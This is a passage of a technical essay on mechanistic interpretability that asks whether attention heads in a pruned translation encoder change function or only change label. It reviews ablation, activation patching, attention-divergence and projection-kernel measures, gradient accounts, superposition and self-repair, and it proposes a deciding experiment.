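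Recent studies often use a version of the strongest-attention rule. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox scored each head by how often its largest weight linked a word to the word it depends on. They then switched off heads one at a time in five small language models to test whether high-scoring heads had a particular effect on how well the model's predictions matched human reading times. The correlations between score and effect were positive in some models and negative in others, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This is weak evidence against syntactic heads, because reading times only indirectly measure what a head does for grammar and the score has no positional baseline. It does show that a high attention score does not reliably indicate a particular effect.

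*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) looked for heads that attend to function words such as "the", "of" and "is". In small models trained on ordinary English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, gave these words the most attention across most categories of a grammar test. In models trained on text with shuffled function words, attention to these words was spread over more heads. Deleting the function words from the test sentences lowered accuracy most in the models trained on ordinary English. This shows that those models rely on function words, but not that the few heads are responsible, because the researchers changed only the sentences.

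The strongest-attention rule has another problem in language models, where many heads give most of their attention to the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes heads that gradually turn into sinks during training. Checking whether the first token has the largest weight misses heads that are still becoming sinks, so the researchers also compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and discarded any head whose attention to the first token had risen for every token in their sample. A study of pruning could have the same problem, since a head might stop being positional because it has become a sink rather than because it has taken on a new function.

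### Testing what a head does

To find out whether a head's attention matters to the model, researchers have to change something in the model and measure the effect.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a direct test in EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, a language model used for translation. The researchers took heads that already attended strongly to words needed to translate an ambiguous phrase, and raised the weight on those words to 0.99. For many of these heads, accuracy did not improve. Lowering the weight caused no significant drop either, so the model did not need these heads to attend to those words. If the heads had already been doing their job as well as they could, lowering the weight should have made the translations worse. The researchers suspected that other heads attending to the same words made up for the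 loss.

Attention scores can also miss heads that matter. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes an experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, in which one head did not stand out on any of six measures, most of them based on attention patterns. The researchers found it only by ablation.

Activation patching is a more specific test than ablation. Researchers run a model on one sentence, but replace the output of one part with the output that the same part produced on a slightly different sentence. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used it on pairs such as these:

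- The man knows **who** the teacher liked
- The man knows **that** the teacher liked

The first sentence is complete, so a full stop should come next, while the second still needs an object, such as "her". If replacing one head's output on the first sentence with its output on the second makes "her" more likely, that head carries information about whether the sentence still needs an object.

For pairs like these, the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds before patching to the odds afterwards. If the model gives a full stop eight times the probability of "her" before patching and only twice the probability afterwards, the score is log(8/2), or about 1.39. If the patch has no effect, the score is 0.

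In Pythia 1B, a small open language model, three heads in the middle layers stood out across seven sentence constructions of this type. To test whether distance explained this, Kumon and Yanaka included sentences about capital cities in which the relevant words were about as far apart, and these produced a different pattern. They then multiplied the three heads' outputs by factors between 0.8 and 1.5. Larger factors mostly improved the model's accuracy on related grammar tests, unless accuracy was already near the maximum. Accuracy also rose on sentences where other words separate a subject from its verb, so the heads may have a more general role than the one that led to their discovery.

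Kumon and Yanaka repeated the patching on checkpoints from different stages of training and found that the heads' scores rose over time. The same approach could track a head's score through pruning, as long as the sentence pairs stay the same.

Several heads can share a function. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used patching to find the heads that determine the sentence structure of a translation. The effect was concentrated in a single component in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse but was more widely distributed in mGPT. When a shared function moves, each head may change too slightly for its label to change.

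A function can also move out of the attention heads. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers switched off heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time while a language model changed the grammatical structure of sentences. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and the heads for 35%. In the 2019 experiments, the encoder's feed-forward networks could adapt during pruning, but labels for heads would not show any functions that moved to those networks.

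### What each measure can show about a change

Causal measures can make a head appear to have changed when it has not. Suppose heads A and B both supply information about the subject that the model uses to choose the verb's ending. Switching off A alone does little harm, but once B is pruned, switching off A causes the model to get verb endings wrong. A's ablation effect has risen sharply, even though A may be doing exactly what it did before.

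| Measure | What a higher value after pruning would show | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a dependency relation | The head attends to the related word more often | Whether the model uses what the head passes on |
| Effect of ablation | The model depends more on the head | Whether the head changed, or its substitutes disappeared |
| Effect of activation patching | Changing the head's output between two sentences affects the prediction more | Whether the head changed, or later parts now use its output differently |
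| Direct contribution to the output | The head itself adds more to the score of the correct token | Any effect that passes through later parts of the model |

The last measure, which Gema and colleagues used to rank heads in language models, is difficult to apply to the 2019 observation because encoder heads in a translation model contribute to an output token's score only through the decoder. Layer-wise relevance propagation does trace contributions back through the decoder, but Voita and colleagues used it only on the full models.

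An attention score can therefore show that a head has changed what it attends to, and a causal measure can show that the model now depends on that head. Concluding that the head has taken on a new function in the translation requires both.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* calculated a head's output using its attention weights from a later checkpoint, and ranked heads by how much this changed the probability of the correct token. This measures the effect of the change in attention itself. The equivalent for a pruned model would be to restore a surviving head's attention weights from before pruning and see whether the translation gets worse.

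Even this would test only the finished model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues pointed out that switching off a part after training does not reveal whether the model needed it to learn. They trained BERT models with a penalty on syntactic attention, which is attention between grammatically related words. These models never developed the more complex grammatical abilities that ordinary BERT models acquire. But among ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so a head's syntactic attention could have mattered during that training without much affecting the final translations.

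## Did the positional heads really change, or only their labels?

The published evidence is not enough to decide. A head could be both positional and syntactic after pruning for at least five reasons, only one of which is that it took over work from a pruned head.

To tell the two possibilities apart, one would have to follow a single head from the full model into a pruned one. The 2019 chart can't be used for this because it doesn't identify individual heads. Voita's blog post about the paper repeats the sentence about drift and adds an animation of the encoder's gates closing during training. But the animation is for the WMT model, not the subtitle model used in the chart, and the animation shows only how likely each gate is to be closed, not what the head attends to.

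### The head may have had both functions already

Pruning can raise the share of multi-functional heads without changing any head. Suppose that 3 of the 48 heads in a full encoder are both positional and syntactic. If pruning leaves six heads, including those three, their share rises from one in sixteen to one in two. This is plausible because the penalty is the same for every open gate, so a head that does two useful jobs is more worth keeping than a head that does one. Pande and colleagues also found many heads with overlapping labels in unpruned models.

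All the columns of the chart start from the same full model, so that model's labels would largely answer the question. If none of its heads was both positional and syntactic, every head that is both in a later column must have gained a label. Voita and colleagues published a plot of the full subtitle model, with positional heads in purple and syntactic heads in green, but it doesn't give each head's accuracy, so a positional head one point below the syntactic threshold looks the same as one 30 points below it.

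For adjectives, the published accuracies rule out the explanation that only the labels changed. No head in the full subtitle model tracked adjectives, so any positional head that tracked them after pruning must have changed. But adjectives may not be among the relations that the positional heads began to track.

### A small shift may have carried it over the threshold

In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, a change in 1.2% of cases was enough to make a positional head syntactic.

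The paper's description limits how much the positional heads could have changed. Voita and colleagues say the heads with several colours are positional heads that began to track syntax, so these heads must have stayed positional. Such a head attended most to, say, the previous token at least 90% of the time both before and after pruning. Even if the exceptions before and after never coincided, the head attended most to the previous token both times for at least 80% of tokens. A real change is still possible, because the other 20% could include every verb in the text.

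A measure of the whole attention pattern would show the size of the shift better than a label. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single token i, it is

KL = Σⱼ A(i, j) · ln(A(i, j) / A′(i, j))

where A holds the head's attention weights before fine-tuning and A′ the weights afterwards. They average this over all tokens and test texts, and the result is 0 if nothing has changed.

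Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. If the weights go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the other token now has the largest weight, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If they go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the same token still has the largest weight, but the divergence is 0.23. Under the 2019 criteria, only the first, much smaller shift would count as a change.

### Further training may have changed it anyway

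Fine-tuning can change attention even when no heads are pruned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Attention diverged by an average of roughly 7 to 10 per layer in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0 to 1 in the larger Llama-2-7B.

Even light fine-tuning can have this effect. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Attention to rare terms rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 on, with large differences between heads in the same layer.

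However, these models were learning new tasks. Voita and colleagues continued to train a finished translation model on translation, so the extra training should have changed it less. They also link drift to the models with fewer heads. If extra training alone caused the drift, lightly and heavily pruned encoders that trained for equally long should drift about equally. This evidence counts against that explanation, but not strongly, because the paper reports no run that continued training without the penalty.

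### A syntactic head may have become positional

A head with two colours looks the same whichever function it had first. A head that attends from verbs to their subjects uses only the verb tokens to do so. In the 1,000-token example, it could start attending to the previous token from all 880 other tokens and become positional without losing any subjects. A positional head that learned to find every subject would end up in the same state.

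Results from another task suggest that pruning favours positional attention. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve et al., 2019) applied the same kind of gates to a model that summarises news articles. Pruning removed 34 of 64 heads with little loss of quality. All the heads that focus on relative position survived and made up almost half of those left, while scores for syntax fell.

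Their syntax score measures whether a head prefers certain parts of speech, such as nouns, so it could miss a head that links verbs to subjects. The result therefore doesn't contradict the remark about drift, but it doesn't support the idea that positional heads become syntactic when others are pruned. Syntactic labels can also be misleading. When Baan and colleagues pruned a version of the model with sparser attention, the surviving encoder head with the strongest syntactic pattern attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

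### The head may have taken over lost work

The word "drift" suggests this. For it to happen, a head for some relation must have been pruned, a surviving head must have become better at that relation, and the translation must now depend on the surviving head. The chart shows only that every function still had a head when 17 heads were left. Those heads might have had the same functions from the start.

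Baan and colleagues tested individual heads before and after pruning. In the full summarisation model, switching off any single head made no significant difference to the quality of the summaries, except for one head trained to copy words from the article. In the pruned model, switching off any one of six heads did make a significant difference, and most of those six were strongly positional. The surviving heads might do more than they did before pruning, or they might matter more only because pruning removed other heads that could compensate for their loss.

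Takeover is therefore possible, but the 2019 results don't directly support it. Overlap from the start and a small shift are hard to dismiss because the first requires no change in the head and the second requires very little.

### Is it still the same head?

We can say that a head changed only if we can find it again after pruning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, doubt that this is always possible. They start from two studies that seem to conflict. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in the language model BERT and found that, for most tasks, the most important head in each layer had no pattern that a person could easily interpret. But most of the heads that survived pruning in Voita and colleagues' encoders had interpretable patterns.

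Wen and colleagues conjecture that the studies measured different kinds of importance. Disabling a head while the others stay fixed shows how much the existing network relies on it. Pruning during training lets the other heads adapt, so it shows which heads work well together in a smaller network. Wen and colleagues consider the measure that allows adaptation more practical, because nobody normally trains a transformer to cope with losing a head. But if the remaining heads change too much, they no longer correspond one-to-one to the original heads, and findings about them may not apply to the originals.

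The two kinds of importance can differ. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) compares the effects of replacing two sets of 36 heads in a language model, each chosen by a different score. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, immediately rose by 4.1% for the first set and 5.1% for the second. After 2,500 more training updates, the order had reversed, with increases of 0.79% for the first set and 0.67% for the second. This is a modest example, because the sets had 23 heads in common and the final gap is small.

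### Different attention, same answers

Wen and colleagues also question whether attention patterns reveal what a network computes. They studied a language of balanced brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model must identify the type of the last bracket still open. The intuitive solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket.

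A head that attends equally to every token can also provide the information needed to choose the right closing bracket. If the vector it passes on for a closing bracket is the exact opposite of the vector for the matching opening bracket, each completed pair cancels out in the head's sum. After "[()", only the contribution of "[" remains, and later parts of the network can use it to identify the bracket to close as square. If several brackets are open, their vectors can also encode how deeply each is nested, which identifies the innermost one.

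Wen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer transformer makes perfect predictions at any length only if completed pairs cancel in this way. The cancellation applies to the product of attention and value, so the attention weights themselves can vary widely.

They then trained small transformers with two layers and one head per layer. All of them predicted the last closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention mostly didn't match the intuitive solution. To compare two models, they summed the squared differences between corresponding attention weights. Across 40 random starting points, the average was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without. Random attention patterns gave 2.85, so the trained models' patterns differed from each other nearly as much as random ones.

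A clear attention pattern can also be misleading. In a one-layer model trained to copy its input, the head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. A person might call this its function, but it doesn't help with copying, which the model could do through the residual stream without using attention.

For the 2019 labels, this means a head's attention can change without any change in the network's method that matters for the output. It's unclear how often that happens in a translation model. The bracket models were tiny, and the average difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers constrained the first layer. They also started from different random points, whereas every pruned encoder in the 2019 chart began as the same full encoder.

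### Following a head through fine-tuning

That common starting point largely resolves the question of whether we are comparing the same heads. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head of layer 2 in one model need not resemble the third head of layer 2 in a model trained separately. For this reason, *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* compares individual heads only within a training run. But fine-tuning changes the same matrices in small steps, so layer and index identify the same head throughout.

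Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, tracked heads this way in the image model DINOv2. They mapped the attention of individual heads before and after pruning, then switched off the remaining heads one at a time. In one model with 12 heads left, removing a single head lowered accuracy by 53.6%. In nearly all runs they kept the heads' weights frozen, because adjusting them usually harmed the model. Their experiments therefore do not test for drift in trainable heads, but they provide the head-by-head record that the 2019 chart lacks.

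A head can change while keeping the same index, but researchers can measure how similar it is to its earlier version. *DeformAr* (2025) compares each head of a model before and after fine-tuning for named-entity recognition, using the cosine similarity of its attention patterns and of its query, key and value weights. Comparing raw weights can be misleading, because if training rotated a head's queries and keys in the same way, the weights would change but their dot products, and therefore the head's attention, would stay the same.

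### Could the projection kernel measure the change?

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a measure that such rotations don't affect. In the translation model, a head's query matrix turns a vector of 512 numbers into one of 64. It therefore responds to only 64 independent directions in the residual stream, which together form a subspace. The key and value matrices also read from subspaces, and the output matrix writes to one. The projection kernel measures how far two subspaces S and S′ overlap:

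PK(S, S′) = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ

Here m is the number of dimensions (64). θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in S and a direction in S′, θ₂ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The result is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 10 if they share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared different heads within the same model, but their formula would work equally well for one head at two points in training. Their approximation for random subspaces gives an average score of 64²/512 = 8 for the translation model, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A surviving head that scored 60 against its earlier version would still read from or write to nearly the same directions. A score close to 8 would confirm Wen and colleagues' fear that the original head is no longer there in any useful sense.

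A head could change function and still have a high kernel score. Suppose training reversed the sign of every number in a head's query matrix. The subspace would be the same, so the kernel would stay at 64. But every attention score would change sign, and the head would prefer the tokens it used to avoid. A head can also attend differently because its input has changed, even if its weights have not. As Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, the kernel does not directly identify what a head does. It could help show that a head is still comparable with its earlier version, but only attention scores and ablations could show whether the head has a new function.

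### An experiment that would decide

The code that Voita and colleagues released already does much of what is needed. It can start from a trained model, freeze the decoder and save a checkpoint every 2,048 steps, although the example settings keep only the last ten checkpoints.

The experiment would first score every head in the full subtitle model for attention to neighbouring positions and for accuracy on each dependency relation. It should include a separate score for subjects that are not next to their verbs, because a head that attends only to a neighbouring position cannot find them. Repeating these scores at every checkpoint, with the heads identified by layer and index, would show whether a head improved before or after another head's gate closed.

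A control model would start from the same weights and train for just as long with the decoder frozen, but with all gates open and no pruning penalty. The code also lets the user choose which heads are open, so one run could close only the heads that track subjects and another could close the same number of other heads. If a positional head became much better at finding subjects only when the subject heads were closed, that would be strong evidence that it had taken over their function.

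| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Both functions from the start | The head meets both criteria in the full model |
| Small shift | Its accuracy rises by only a few points, as it does for many other heads |
| Further training | It improves about as much in the control model |
| Syntactic head became positional | It tracks the relation in the full model and reaches the 90% positional threshold only later |
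| Takeover | It improves after a head for the same relation closes, but not in the control model, and the translation comes to depend on it |

More than one row could apply to the same head, which is a reason to record the size of each change as well as the head's label.

Researchers would need to repeat all this with different random seeds for both the full model and the pruning. Baan and colleagues trained two summarisation models that differed only in their starting weights, and only one had a head that focused on locations. Researchers couldn't match heads across seeds by index, but they could count how often positional heads change and measure by how much.

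The last step is to ablate the changed head. Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention changed most during fine-tuning generally weren't those with the most task-important components, so a large change in attention is not evidence that the model uses it. If the head now seems to track subjects, the test should use sentences in which the subject is some distance from its verb. If it does track them, ablating it should cause more wrong verb endings in the Russian translation than ablating the same head in the full and control models, and should affect adjective endings much less. If the head's new attention matters, restoring its attention weights from before pruning should also produce wrong verb endings.

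## Why would a head take on a second function when others are removed?

Voita and colleagues reported that the remaining heads can change function but did not explain why. The most likely cause is ordinary training. When pruning removes a useful head, the translation loss rises on the cases that head handled, and further training adjusts the remaining weights to reduce it. This is an inference from how gradient training generally works, since the 2019 paper contains no gradient measurements. Results from other models make parts of this explanation more plausible, but they also suggest ways a network could recover without any head changing its function.

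### How the loss could redirect a surviving head

In a fully trained model, the gradient of the loss, averaged over the training data, is nearly zero, so further training changes little. Suppose a gate then closes the only head that carries information from subjects to verbs. More Russian verbs get the wrong ending, the loss on those sentences rises, and the average gradient is no longer near zero. Further training now adjusts the remaining weights to reduce these errors. The penalty on open gates doesn't directly affect those weights, because it depends only on the gates' own parameters.

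The effect on a surviving head's attention follows from the attention formula. For one token, let aⱼ be the head's attention weight on token j, and let vⱼ be the vector that the head would pass on from j. The head's output is o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. If sⱼ is the score of token j before the softmax, and g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to o, then

∂L/∂sⱼ = aⱼ · g·(vⱼ − o)

Training raises sⱼ if shifting the output from o towards vⱼ would lower the loss. So the subject's score goes up if information about the subject would improve the translation. But the size of the change is proportional to aⱼ, the attention the subject already receives, so a head that almost completely ignores a word will be slow to start attending to it.

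In the 2019 procedure, a head could take over another's function before the pruning. Because the gates varied randomly from batch to batch, the other heads trained on some batches without the subject head long before its gate closed permanently. If another head learned to find subjects in those batches, closing the subject head would raise the loss less and its gate would be more likely to close, so the takeover would help cause the pruning as well as result from it.

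Only attention moves information between words, so if the subject head is removed, other heads have to do its work, but they can share it. Several heads could each improve a little, or two previous-token heads in successive layers could carry information from a subject two words back, one step per layer, without changing where they attend.

A network can also adapt without changing the weights of its remaining heads. Książek and colleagues kept only 6 of the 144 heads in one version of their image model and froze them, so training could change only the other parameters. The model still classified 75.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.6% when it kept 24 heads. A good score after pruning and retraining is therefore not evidence that the surviving heads have new functions.

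### Removing one head changes the gradients of others

The account above holds only if removing one head changes the gradients of the others. Guo and Sheridan (2026) checked this in *Greedy-Gnorm*, using BERT-type encoder-only language models. Removing a single head changed the gradients of the query matrices in that head's layer and in other layers.

Their pruning method depends on this result. It scores each head by multiplying the sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value matrices. It then removes the head with the lowest score, recalculates all the scores for the smaller model, and repeats. On a financial sentiment task, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.8% with all its heads to 90.1% with about a fifth of them. This was better than a method that ranked heads once, before pruning, by how concentrated their attention was. The comparison doesn't show how much the recalculation helped,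 because the two methods also score heads differently.

The result is limited evidence for drift. Some change in the gradients is almost inevitable, since later layers receive different inputs and earlier heads now affect the output through those altered layers. Guo and Sheridan also took the gradient of the size of the model's output, not of its errors. That gradient measures how strongly a weight affects the output, but not how the weight should change to repair the lost function. Their score also keeps only the gradient's size, not its direction. They never retrained the pruned models, so no head could learn anything. The experiment confirms that the effects of a removal spread through the network, but not that they push any particular head towards the missing function.

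### Two functions in one attention score

A head can have two functions because its attention score can be a sum of two terms. In the first layer of the translation model, the vector of each token is a word vector x plus a positional encoding p. If M stands for the head's query and key matrices combined, the score between tokens i and j is

(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀM(xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ + xᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMxⱼ

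The first term on the right depends only on the two words, and the second only on their positions. The vectors in later layers don't separate this neatly, but the score is still a sum of 64 products, some of which can reflect position while others reflect grammar.

Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. Its positional term adds 4 to the score of the previous token. Its syntactic term adds 6 to the score of the subject, but only when the attending token is a verb. All other scores are 0.

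For a token that is not a verb, the previous token receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86% of the attention. For a verb whose subject is further away, the subject receives e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴ + 8), or about 87%, and the previous token about 12%. If the subject is directly before the verb, the two terms add up to 10, and the subject receives more than 99.9%. Since most tokens are not verbs, this head could meet the 2019 criteria for both a positional and a syntactic head.

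Training could produce the syntactic term gradually. The table shows what happens as that term grows, for a verb whose subject is not the previous word.

| Syntactic term | Attention to the subject | Attention to the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 86% |
| 2 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 87% | 12% |

The 2019 accuracy measure counts only the token with the largest weight. For this verb, it would count the subject as found only once the term passed 4, although attention had been shifting gradually from the start.

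Real heads vary their behaviour from token to token. *SparseLoRA* (2025) plots the attention of three heads on a sample text and concludes that a head which spreads its attention evenly for one token may be critical for another.

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define a head as acting positionally if its scores stay in place when the earlier tokens swap positions, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. They proved that a head can do both for the same query and input only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. This rules out only being purely positional and purely symbolic at once, so it is consistent with the head in the example, which acts positionally for most tokens and combines positional and symbolic information for verbs.

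Urrutia and colleagues also proved that a single head can find the last occurrence of a given symbol, a task that requires such a combination because the head has to match the symbol and also prefer later positions. In the language model Gemma 2, they found a head that scored high on both kinds of behaviour, but the two scores were negatively correlated across the whole model. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, not by adding a positional encoding. Also, "symbolic" attention need not follow grammar.

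Even if one head can combine both kinds of attention, training may not produce a combination. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a single attention layer that learns to imitate a target mixing attention by position with attention by content. The layer receives both word vectors and positional vectors. The best solution was either positional or content-based, and it switched abruptly from positional to content-based as the amount of training data grew. Their layer is much simpler than a translation model's, with a single matrix for queries and keys and no trainable value matrix, but the result suggests that a second function might sometimes replace the first instead of joining it.

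### Both functions share one output

The two terms can direct attention to different words, but the head has only one value matrix and one block of the output matrix. It therefore transforms the information from a given word in the same way, whichever term directed attention there.

In "The army completely destroyed the old city", the two-function head attends from "completely" to "army" because "army" is the previous word, and from "destroyed" to "army" because "army" is the subject. It therefore adds almost the same vector to both tokens. Two separate heads could write to different directions in the residual stream, and later layers could use the direction to distinguish a previous word from a subject. With one head, later layers need other information to make this distinction.

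The attending token's vector normally contains information about whether the token is a verb, so a feed-forward network could learn to treat the head's output as the subject if the token is a verb and as the previous word otherwise. This works less well when the head divides its attention between the two words, because its output is then a blend of both. When the head attends to the subject instead of the previous word, the verb also loses most of the information about the previous word. Training would favour this exchange only if the subject helped the translation more, or if another head still supplied the previous word.

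The replacement head also writes to different directions from the pruned head. Either its output matrix has to change, or later encoder layers have to learn to read the information from the new directions. The decoder was frozen, so it could not adapt in this way.

### Why might a positional head be the one to change?

One hypothesis is that positional heads can take on a second function more easily because they already partly perform it. Related words are often neighbours, so a head that attends to an adjacent word already links some of the word pairs in many grammatical relations. This advantage is probably smaller for objects, since an article often stands between a verb and its object.

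Suppose pruning removes the subject head but leaves a previous-token head. When the subject comes right before the verb, the surviving head already attends to it, so training can first adjust that head's value and output matrices to carry the information the verb ending requires. Because the same matrices apply to every word, they would also carry this information for distant subjects, and the gradient would start to favour attending to those too. Voita and colleagues did not test this sequence.

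The gradient formula also gives a reason for doubt. In the ten-token example, a purely positional head gives a distant subject less than 2% of its attention, while a head that attends equally to all tokens gives it 10%. Other things being equal, the second head's score for the subject would change about six times as fast. Positional heads should therefore be slow to learn to attend to distant words.

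Pruning itself might make the remaining heads attend less sharply. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) suggests that this happens through a "ripple effect", in which removing heads changes what later layers receive. If the same thing happened in the translation encoder, distant words would receive more attention and therefore a stronger gradient. The paper proposes the effect to explain other measurements, and applying it to the translation model is a further guess.

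Other heads could also take on the second function. A head that already attends from verbs to their objects has queries that identify verbs, so it would only have to learn to recognise subjects. Heads that do almost nothing are also candidates, because they have no existing function to lose. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) describes heads that attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which it calls dormant instead of redundant. It reports that they became useful after the researchers reset their weights and trained them briefly. However, the 2019 penalty would have tended to switch off idle heads early.

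Positional heads may appear in the remark about drift simply because they were among the last heads pruned. If functions moved to surviving heads at random, many would end up in positional heads, even if those heads were no better suited to the task than any others.

### How heads divide up work in a solvable model

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a model simple enough that they could derive equations for the whole of training. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal. The task is to output that vector, whose position changes from one sequence to the next. The signal is a weighted sum of several hidden directions, which stay fixed throughout training while the weights vary between sequences.

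The model consists only of attention heads. Each head has one trainable vector and scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with the token. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the model's output is the unweighted average of what the heads retrieve.

Training has two phases. If the signal has a non-zero average, all the heads first move towards that average and remain nearly identical. Later, they separate and learn the hidden directions in order, starting with the one along which the signal varies most. If the vectors have D entries, the first phase takes a number of examples roughly proportional to D, and the heads begin to separate after a number proportional to D log D.

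Every head aligns with each new direction, about half of them positively and half negatively. With two directions and four heads, each head ends up with a different combination of signs. When Sagitova and colleagues trained a similar model to detect handwritten digits, each softmax head also learned a mixture of several digits. With a different normalisation, which makes all the heads compete for the same total attention, they tended to learn single directions or distinct digits. So heads can have mixed functions without any pruning, and how mixed they are depends partly on how the model combines the heads.

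Heads can also change roles. In runs with eight heads, the first split was sometimes uneven, with too many heads on one side of a direction. Some of them later moved to the other side, which evened out the split and lowered the loss. This is the closest thing in the model to functional drift, because a head changes roles in response to what the other heads are doing. But it happened during ordinary training, with no heads removed.

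Sagitova and colleagues ran a pruning experiment, starting with eight trained heads and four hidden directions. They removed heads one at a time and rescaled the output to make up for the missing ones. They could remove about four heads without a significant loss, leaving roughly one per direction, but removing more raised the error. They did not retrain the model, so the experiment explains why many heads can be redundant but does not test whether the remaining heads would take on new functions.

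This model is very different from a pruned translation encoder. It has one attention layer, with no feed-forward networks or residual stream, and its main version has no value matrices. Its tokens have no grammar. Its heads receive no information about position, so none of them can be a positional head.

### When functions have to share too few dimensions

Pruning also reduces the space available for comparing tokens. In a layer of the translation encoder, the total length of the keys falls from 512 with all eight heads to 64 with one.

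Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, calculated how many relations between items an attention layer can distinguish. For token vectors of a fixed length, the total length of the keys must grow in proportion to the number of relations, apart from a logarithmic factor. In Adler's simplest construction, each item has a key made of random +1s and −1s, and each query is a copy of the key it should match. With 64 entries, the right match scores 64, while a wrong one typically scores about 8 above or below zero. When token vectors share dimensions, relations within a head also interfere with one another, and the interference grows with the number of relations the head handles.

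Adler argues that trained models can lose many heads because they have more capacity than they use. The first removals would then require little sharing, while later ones would force each surviving head to handle more relations. That fits the remark that drift appeared in models with fewer heads. But Adler counts links between individual items, such as "destroyed" and "army", whereas a grammatical function covers a whole class of word pairs. The theory therefore doesn't predict how many grammatical functions fit in a head of 64 dimensions. It also covers only one layer and leaves out the value and output matrices, although Adler found similar effects in experiments that included them.

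*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a related effect in small networks without attention. In its example, a network has to store five features in two dimensions. If the features are often active together, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is rarely active, the network can store more of them in overlapping directions, which the paper calls superposition.

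The drawback is interference. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72° apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 0.31 of any active neighbour. This does little harm if neighbours are rarely active at the same time. If each feature is active in one input out of 20, independently of the others, then when a given feature is active, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the other four is too. If each is active half the time, the chance is 94%.

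The subject function resembles a rare feature, because a head needs it only for verbs. Attention to the previous word resembles a frequent one, because a positional head applies it to nearly every token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may require cleaner directions. By analogy, two syntactic functions that apply to different words should share a head more easily than a syntactic and a positional function. The analogy is loose, because the toy networks store features in a vector and do not choose between tokens. They also learned to share dimensions while training from scratch, not after losing parts.

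Mixed functions can also arise without a shortage of space. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which single neurons came to respond to several features because of noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity. The 2019 gates also combined noise with a penalty, though neither acts on single neurons in the way that Lecomte and colleagues studied. A head with two functions after pruning would therefore not prove that the encoder had run out of room to keep them separate.

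## Do remaining heads take over lost functions without retraining?

When a transformer loses a head, other parts of the network can compensate for some of the loss without any retraining, an effect researchers call self-repair. Voita and colleagues pruned heads while training the encoder, so the drift they reported could combine this immediate compensation with learned changes. Experiments that remove heads without further training measure the immediate compensation separately.

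### How many heads can go

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a trained English–French translation model with 16 heads in every attention layer and set the output of chosen heads to zero. When they removed encoder heads one at a time, only 8 of the 96 removals significantly changed the BLEU score from its original 36.05, and four of those eight raised it.

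Removing all but the best head in a layer hardly affected performance for most layers, but doing so in the last layer of decoder–encoder attention lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

To prune across the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed a ranking. They gave each head a mask ξ, which works like a gate fixed at 1 or 0, and calculated

I = E|∂L/∂ξ|

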